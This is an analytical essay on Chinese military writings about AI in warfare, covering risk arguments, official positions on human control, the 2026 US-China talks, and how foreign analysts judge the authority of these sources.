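Xu and Yang began with an arms race. Militaries can't yet guarantee that AI is robust or predictable, they wrote, but no great power dares to fall behind, so all of them take risks in what amounts to a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each state ranks the outcomes, from best to worst, as follows:

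1. It deploys and its rival holds back.
2. Both hold back.
3. Both deploy.
4. It holds back and its rival deploys.

Deploying is then the better choice whatever the rival does, although both states would prefer the second outcome to the third.

Military AI is a prisoner's dilemma only if each state would rather deploy alone than have both hold back, and Xu and Yang did not argue for that ranking. If immature systems cause enough accidents, holding back together could be better than deploying alone. The game would then be a stag hunt, in which each state is willing to hold back as long as it trusts the other to do the same. Reliable inspection could solve a stag hunt, but it would not be enough in a prisoner's dilemma played only once, because a state that knew its rival was holding back would still gain by deploying. The second risk Xu and Yang identified, unreliability, makes the stag hunt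 more plausible.

On reliability, they observed that battlefields are complex and change quickly, and that having many AI systems on the same battlefield adds to both problems. The systems may interpret events in conflicting ways, which raises the chance of accidents. They also expected an enemy to try to break in and feed the systems "toxic" data. This warning about data is the best-supported part of the essay, because it assumes only that an enemy will behave as enemies do in war. Poisoning requires some access to the training data, sensors or updates. The learning that Yuan, Ye and Qin propose would widen that access, since much of the new data would come from watching an enemy who could act deceptively.

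The third risk was that human supervision would weaken or vanish at every level from tactics to strategy. Xu and Yang imagined a fully automated battlefield where AI quickly locates targets, from missile silos to aircraft carriers, and designs fast, precise strikes on them. The other side would have less time to respond and so a stronger reason to strike first.

A shorter warning time encourages a first strike only if a country would lose much of its ability to fight back by waiting. The danger is therefore greatest when AI makes a country's forces easier to find and destroy, and much smaller when its missiles could survive an attack. Faster analysis might also help a defender recognize a false alarm. Missile silos are the worrying item on Xu and Yang's list because a search for them could look like preparation for a nuclear attack, even if the searching side intended only a conventional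 war.

Xu and Yang also expected cheap swarms and low casualties to lower the threshold for war, but leaders would still have to consider retaliation and economic damage. The related risk of misunderstanding seems a stronger concern, since one side may have to guess whether the other's autonomous underwater vehicle is scouting or attacking. Yang and Gao noted a year later that action against drones can itself escalate a conflict.

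Their final concern was proliferation. AI develops through civilian products and exists largely as software, so it is harder to track than other security technologies. Xu and Yang compared its spread over global networks to scattering radioactive material around the world. Software is easier to copy than the comparison suggests, but it is also less dangerous without drones, explosives or access to a target's computers. Despite the essay's title, Xu and Yang proposed no specific way to manage any of these risks.

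### Academy officers on nuclear weapons and arms control

Current and former AMS officers have raised some of these concerns at the Beijing Xiangshan Forum, a defense conference that China hosts. Yao Yunzhu, a retired major general who directed the Academy's center on US-China defense relations, told an earlier forum that AI might reduce casualties but was making conflict more likely. According to the South China Morning Post, Yao said fighting might become more acceptable if machines replaced people in combat. This argument is close to Xu and Yang's about the threshold for war and has the same gap.

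CGTN's *Beijing Xiangshan Forum* (2024) reports an interview at the forum with Lieutenant General He Lei, a former vice president of AMS. When the interviewer raised the no-first-use initiative that China had put forward in July 2024, he said that China firmly opposed nuclear war and nuclear proliferation. His answer matches the government's position, but it does not settle what role AI should have in warning systems or nuclear command.

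In April 2025, Zhang Gaosheng, a civilian at the China Institute of International Studies, warned that AI in nuclear command and communications could increase the risk of miscalculation, technical vulnerability and unintended escalation, according to the Jamestown Foundation. Joe Biden and Xi had by then agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their agreement does not cover the warnings and assessments that lead up to that decision, so a leader with full control could still act on an AI system's mistake.

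In September 2026, AMS researcher Xie Siqiang warned in *推动智能向善，共筑安全屏障* ("Promote AI for good and build a security barrier together") that biased data could magnify strategic misjudgements and that out-of-control autonomous systems could escalate a conflict. Xie wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for rules. Xie also cited with approval a call by Gilles Carbonnier, vice president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, for a binding mechanism to keep lethal autonomous weapons under effective human control, but proposed no treaty text, ban or method of inspection.

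Pei Yongzhen reported in *直面风险挑战 探寻解决之道* (2026) ("Facing risks and challenges, seeking solutions") that the AMS researcher Shang Shimin told the forum that humanity was unknowingly giving up control of technology. Guo Xiaobing, an arms control specialist at another Chinese research body, explained that the nuclear model is hard to copy because AI changes quickly, has civilian as well as military uses and involves many more actors. Rules therefore lag behind, and inspectors have less to check. They can count missiles, but a software update could give an ordinary drone new autonomy without any visible change.

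These Academy figures all spoke as individuals, and neither Xie's byline nor Pei's report mentions the War Research Institute. Xie's essay closely follows government language, so it is better evidence of the official line than of independent thinking at AMS.

### The government's position

China has presented its policy through diplomats and the defense ministry. On December 13, 2021, disarmament ambassador Li Song submitted a position paper on regulating military AI to a review conference of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, as Zhu Rongsheng of Tsinghua University recorded in *人工智能军事化的挑战及中美合作应对探讨* (2021) ("The challenges of militarizing AI and a US-China response"). The position paper has state authority, unlike newspaper essays.

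Defense ministry spokesman Jiang Bin restated the position on March 11, 2026, in *人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控* (2026) ("Human primacy must be upheld in military applications of AI"), when asked about American use of AI in operations against Venezuela and Iran. He criticized letting AI influence war decisions excessively and giving algorithms power over life and death, and warned of a disaster like the one in the film *The Terminator*. The published English version of his answer includes a demand, absent from the Chinese version, that all relevant weapon systems be under human control. Pei's report from the Xiangshan Forum attributes the same demand to experts there.

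The statement conflicts with at least part of the 2019 AMS essay. An air defense system with authority to fire can kill a pilot, so its algorithm would have power over life and death. The two could be consistent if "human primacy" means that officers set the rules and can switch the system off. Jiang did not define the term or say when a person must act during an attack, and criticism of American conduct does not establish what PLA units may delegate.

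The American position is also ambiguous. The Swedish peace research institute SIPRI (2026) notes that the United States affirms human control over nuclear decisions but prefers "human judgement" for conventional force. China has not joined the US-led 2023 political declaration on military AI. It favors negotiation centered on the UN, where Washington has less influence over the terms.

### The Trump-Xi talks

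The two governments began to deal with each other directly in 2026. In September they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The channel could help with the misunderstandings that Xu and Yang feared, but only if officials respond to each other before autonomous systems on either side act.

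Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed on human involvement in military AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He described the agreement in different ways, saying that humans should always take part in "any" military decision AI makes, but also that AI should not be autonomous in "major" military actions and that no major operation should start without a person involved.

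The Chinese account was more general. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Xinhua presented this as Xi's proposal, reported no agreement on it, and did not mention military decisions. Xi may have agreed to more in private, but Bessent's version relies on an American official's word.

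The difference between "any" and "major" affects what the PLA could automate. A rule covering any military decision would forbid the tactical authority that the AMS authors wanted to give machines in 2019, while one covering only major operations would leave their scheme almost intact, because they already left the decision to start combat to people. By late November, neither government had explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

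## How foreign analysts read the writings and how much authority they give them

Many English-speaking readers first met these ideas in Elsa Kania's 2017 report *Battlefield Singularity*. Kania, then an adjunct fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued that the PLA had long looked for weak points in American forces and now meant to overtake them by innovating. PLA strategists expected AI to matter as much in the next kind of war as information technology does in the current one. They also feared falling a generation behind the United States again, as the PLA had when computers and precision weapons changed warfare.

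### What *Battlefield Singularity* rests on

Kania worked from Chinese press reports, government plans, journal articles, patents and conversations with academics at NDU. Her title comes from Chen Hanghui of the Nanjing Army Command College, who wrote on a PLA website in March 2016 that war might reach a "singularity" (奇点), a point at which combat moves too fast for the human mind. Commanders would then keep ultimate authority without taking part in each decision, and machines would do most of the fighting. Kania attributes the idea to "certain PLA thinkers", but her notes for it all cite Chen's article.

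Kania's report draws less on AMS than the Academy's reputation might suggest, and NDU professors appear in her notes more often than AMS researchers do. Across some 335 notes, she identifies four AMS authors: He Lei, then a vice president of the Academy; Yuan Yi; Xia Wenjun; and Jia Daojin of the Strategic Research Department. The articles she cites by them appeared between June 2016 and June 2017, before the reorganization that created the War Research Institute, so none of them is the institute's work. She also relies on the Academy's journal for its summary of a 2016 workshop where scholars from AMS, NDU and the National University of Defense Technology discussed AlphaGo, the Google program that had just beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol. Her note identifying Yuan as an AMS researcher makes it more likely that Yuan was the lead author of the Academy's April 2019 essay on command.

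Kania's best evidence came from a command body, the CMC's Joint Staff Department, which wrote in the party journal *Qiushi* in August 2016 that the PLA should use the "tremendous potential" of AI in command, planning and decision support. This supports her forecast that the PLA would concentrate on AI for commanders, wargames and training, while the American military began with narrower tasks such as analyzing drone video.

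Kania's forecast about autonomy was more tentative. She thought the PLA might be more willing than the United States to take people out of the loop, partly because its leaders distrust their own personnel and might find machines more reliable. But PLA commanders also dislike delegating and might be just as reluctant to delegate to machines, so she considered full autonomy unlikely in the near term. It is hard to see what evidence would have counted against this forecast, and Kania openly gave the reason, which was that she could find no formal PLA strategy for AI.

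When Kania testified in June 2019 to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, she could cite Xi's call at the October 2017 party congress to speed up the development of military intelligentization. Her 2021 article in the *Journal of Strategic Studies* kept the main thesis and compared the PLA with academic theories of why militaries innovate. Neither the testimony nor the article gave Chen's singularity more official standing than it had in 2016.

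### Larger samples

Studies that cover many articles give less weight to any single striking one. Pollpeter and Kerrigan of CNA, an American research organization, surveyed Chinese articles on "intelligent warfare" in 2021. *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare?* (Puranen and Kukkola, 2025) compares the Chinese debate with the Russian one. *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (Lim, 2026) counts phrases in *PLA Daily*.

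| Study | Chinese texts used | Main conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Pollpeter and Kerrigan | 52 articles from party, government and PLA media, October 2017 to December 2020 | Most writers keep people in command, especially of strategy, but a minority expect machines to replace them |
| Puranen and Kukkola | Books, journal articles and shorter press pieces, January 2014 to October 2024 | China's leaders define the official "form of warfare", which is still informatized |
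| Lim | More than 145,000 *PLA Daily* articles, January 2018 to June 2026 | The newspaper affirms the commander's final authority increasingly often |

The idea in Chen's article that war will outrun human commanders is closer to the minority view in the CNA survey. Most of the writers surveyed did not define intelligent warfare. Those who defended human command argued that people design and build the weapons, that war aims to influence a human enemy, and that machines lack ingenuity. Pollpeter and Kerrigan thought many of them had absorbed the Marxist and Maoist teaching that people decide wars. If so, some of these statements may express orthodoxy and be a poor guide to how the PLA designs its command systems. A survey of articles also can't show which writers have influence.

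Puranen and Kukkola marked the references to AI in their sources, grouped them by theme and reduced the themes to "core assumptions" that Chinese or Russian writers share. The method is good at finding what these writers agree on. They are less careful with official texts. They credit the 2013 *Science of Military Strategy* to NDU, although it is the AMS edition, and they read the 2015 white paper as foreseeing intelligentization when it forecast informatized war.

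Lim found 45 articles in 2018 that explicitly left the final decision, or responsibility for it, with a human commander, and 153 in 2025. The newspaper's AI coverage also grew over those years, from 967 articles to 2,513, so the share of such articles rose only from about 5 percent to about 6 percent. Lim counted articles by matching keywords and nearby phrases, so the figures measure how often a formula appears, not each article's argument.

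Lim's view of the newspaper's authority is more useful than the trend. *PLA Daily* is the CMC's organ and prints nothing without authorization. Lim therefore treats a message it has repeated for years as an institutional commitment, but accepts that the message can't show what officers privately believe. This seems right for the repeated message, but it doesn't make every essay official, because the newspaper also published Yang and Gao's 2021 forecast that people would do much less in the decision loop.

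### The case for treating the writings as a guide to policy

An analyst who treats AMS writing as a guide to what the PLA will do has to accept three claims:

1. AMS drafts the PLA's doctrine.
2. What AMS publishes reflects those drafts.
3. The forces then train and buy equipment accordingly.

There is strong evidence that AMS drafts doctrine. In *China's Evolving Perspectives on Network Warfare* (China Brief, 2015), Joe McReynolds judged that it does far more to shape Chinese strategic thought than its academic counterparts do in the United States. This influence is harder to attribute to a particular author, because AMS also employs medical researchers and chemical defense specialists, and an essayist there may never have worked on a regulation. A vice president such as He Lei would presumably know what the Academy was drafting, but most bylines give much less information about the author's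 role.

Showing that published work reflects the drafts is harder, because the drafts are secret. McReynolds made an exception for the AMS *Science of Military Strategy*, which dozens of senior authors wrote over several years and the Academy vetted heavily. He was much less impressed by PLA officers who theorize "loosely and grandiosely" about information warfare, since they often speak only for themselves.

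The 2013 AMS edition gives some support to his trust in the book. While official publications still denied that the Chinese military had ever supported hacking, this vetted text acknowledged network attack forces and divided them into military units, teams in civilian ministries that the PLA had authorized, and outside groups that the state could mobilize. Yet McReynolds suspected that the word "authorized" reflected a power struggle, and that the PLA was using even a consensus document to assert control over the civilian ministries' hackers.

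His exception also helps very little with intelligentized warfare. The last known AMS edition contains almost nothing on AI, so analysts must rely mostly on signed articles for the Academy's views, and McReynolds trusted that kind of source least.

The claim about training and purchases is the weakest of the three. Puranen and Kukkola describe how it did not hold in Russia. Before 2022, Russian theorists wrote that information superiority would decide future wars and that armed struggle was losing its central place, but the Russian armed forces kept planning and developing weapons for high-tech limited wars and nuclear deterrence. A *PLA Daily* essay of October 1, 2026, *军规先于算法* ("Military rules come before algorithms"), similarly argues that muskets, tanks and nuclear weapons did not change war by themselves, and that a technical advantage does not automatically become fighting ability.

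China's military strategic guidelines still name informatized war. This limits a defense that could be made of the claim, that China gives theory a more formal route into planning, because that route runs through the guidelines. The leadership designs them after identifying the current form of war and the main direction of threat. Wuthnow and Fravel (2022), in *China’s military strategy for a ‘new era’*, concluded that the version the CMC adopted in 2019 reflected a determination to focus the PLA on what was necessary and achievable. They thought that new operational concepts, rapid modernization or a changed strategic landscape might lead to a bigger revision later. Until the guidelines change, a purchase that matches an essay may have another cause, such as American practice or the war in Ukraine.

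Foreign analysts can attribute theorists' views to the PLA as a whole even when they know the difference well. In *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead* (2021), Bassler and Noon began by stating that the PLA had not yet adopted a definition of intelligentization or a formal plan for it, and that the theorists' writings were "not authoritative". Later, within a single paragraph, they went from describing what theorists say about dominating enemy commanders psychologically to writing that "the PLA plans to employ all available tools" to reduce an enemy's will to resist. Kania anticipated this problem in a footnote explaining that her use of "the PLA" did not mean its leaders held a unified view.

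### Did the 2020 textbook change doctrine?

Analysts' conclusions about NDU's 2020 *Science of Military Strategy* depend heavily on how much authority they give the book. Mayer (2025), in *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, calls it "a decisive doctrinal turn" that makes intelligentized warfare the dominant model of future conflict, and argues that the United States and its allies should adjust their defense plans in response. Joel Wuthnow, in his 2021 China Brief article, found new detail in the book but no fundamental rethinking of strategy.

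The book's postscript and its chapters on the services give some support to Mayer, a doctoral student in business administration who focuses on security studies. But Mayer quotes no passage on intelligentized warfare and does not compare the book with earlier editions. The short article also discusses artificial general intelligence and the Chinese company DeepSeek's language models without tying either to a passage in the book.

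Wuthnow compared the 2020 book with the 2017 version. The 2020 book has 452 pages, up from 442, and keeps the same three-part structure. Its only new chapter is about joint logistics, and the main text still describes current wars as informatized. Wuthnow calls the series doctrinal teaching material, as distinct from doctrine itself. He thinks the authors probably had access to classified material, including the military strategic guidelines, so the book deserves more weight than a newspaper essay.

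His conclusion may understate the change because he compared the book only with the 2017 revision, which already contained some references to intelligentization. A comparison with the original 2015 text might show a clearer shift.

Even so, Wuthnow's reading is much better supported. A change in a strategy textbook does not necessarily change how units fight, and he noted that the core texts on campaigns and tactics had fallen well behind. The last edition of NDU's often-cited *Science of Campaigns* dated from 2006. *PLA Daily* also wrote in October 2026 that the intelligentized form of war was only beginning to appear, which would be odd if the 2020 book had settled the PLA's view of war.

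### What the new dictionary can show

By late November 2026 the PLA had begun issuing the new *Junyu* to its forces. Kang and Jia put the revision at more than 80 percent of the content, but AI need not account for much of it. Most of what they describe is the vocabulary of a reorganized, informatized force. The PLA had reorganized since the previous edition, and the new *Junyu* has categories for the aerospace, cyberspace, information support and joint logistics forces. It also defines more than 30 core concepts of the party's current military thought, such as Xi's goal for building a strong army. Entries containing "joint" cover command, firepower and support, and information terms appear in operations, political work and logistics.

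The new entry on saturation attack by unmanned swarms gives the PLA a common term but may do little to change its strategy. Kania noted that the 2011 edition already defined an "artificial intelligence weapon" as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy targets automatically. PLA strategy still focused on informatized war for years afterward.

The AMS compiler's reference to *future* "informatized conditions" when introducing the dictionary also suggests that the Academy had not formally replaced informatized war as its picture of the future. But the phrase could be habit, since PLA officials have used it for many years. Kang and Jia do not report whether the dictionary defines intelligentized warfare, and even if it does, that would not mean the CMC had based its strategy on such a war.

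### Xi's instruction and the August articles

No AMS publication has the authority of an instruction from Xi. On July 30, 2026, he led a Politburo study session on military modernization. According to Xinhua's *Xi Focus* (2026), he called for more military use of unmanned intelligent technologies and for further development of the "network information system" to "gradually establish an intelligent military system". The lecturer at the session came from the CMC's strategic planning office, not from AMS.

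Xi's remarks, as reported by Xinhua, are much better evidence of priorities than an essay is, and they make it hard to dismiss intelligentization as an interest of only a few theorists. They also fit a cautious reading. Xi asked for a gradual process built on information networks, which are the foundation of informatized war. Xinhua does not report him announcing a new form of war or discussing which decisions machines may make. He also wanted better supervision of major projects as part of the fight against corruption, so he evidently did not assume that money spent on modernization would produce working weapons.

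A month later, Sizov (2026), in *Китайські військові підтверджують провідну роль штучного інтелекту у майбутніх війнах* ("Chinese military confirms the leading role of AI in future wars"), described two articles from the latest issue of the Academy's journal, *China Military Science*. The piece appeared on the Ukrainian site InternetUA and apparently drew on Bloomberg. In the first article, Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, head of the Army Engineering University, wanted the PLA to collect vast amounts of combat data, use algorithms to produce the best plans and let AI automate decisions in real time. Zhu also expected cognitive warfare to be at the core of advanced combat power, and argued that fairly small investments in areas such as hypersonic weapons and unmanned systems could bring large strategic gains.

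The second article came from scholars at Zhu's university and the National University of Defense Technology. They proposed stronger human-machine decision-making, with algorithms and big data helping commanders process information and draw up plans. Their proposal is closer than Zhu's call for automation to the human command that *PLA Daily* keeps affirming, although Zhu and these scholars may have had different kinds of decisions in mind.

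The headline overstates the articles' authority. Two journal articles do not amount to confirmation by the Chinese military, even when a serving general writes one. Publication shows that the Academy's editors considered the arguments worth printing. The authors came from other institutions, so the articles are not evidence of what AMS researchers think, let alone those at the War Research Institute. They do suggest that Xi's priorities were close to the concerns of senior military academics in the summer of 2026. It is difficult to tell who was following whom, because Zhu may have written the article before Xi spoke.

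Foreign readers may soon have fewer translations to check such claims against. The US Air Force plans to end funding for the civilian staff of its China Aerospace Studies Institute, which published the English version of the 2020 NDU textbook that Mayer's references link to. Specialists who read Chinese can manage without the institute's translations, but others would have to rely more on news summaries like the one from August.
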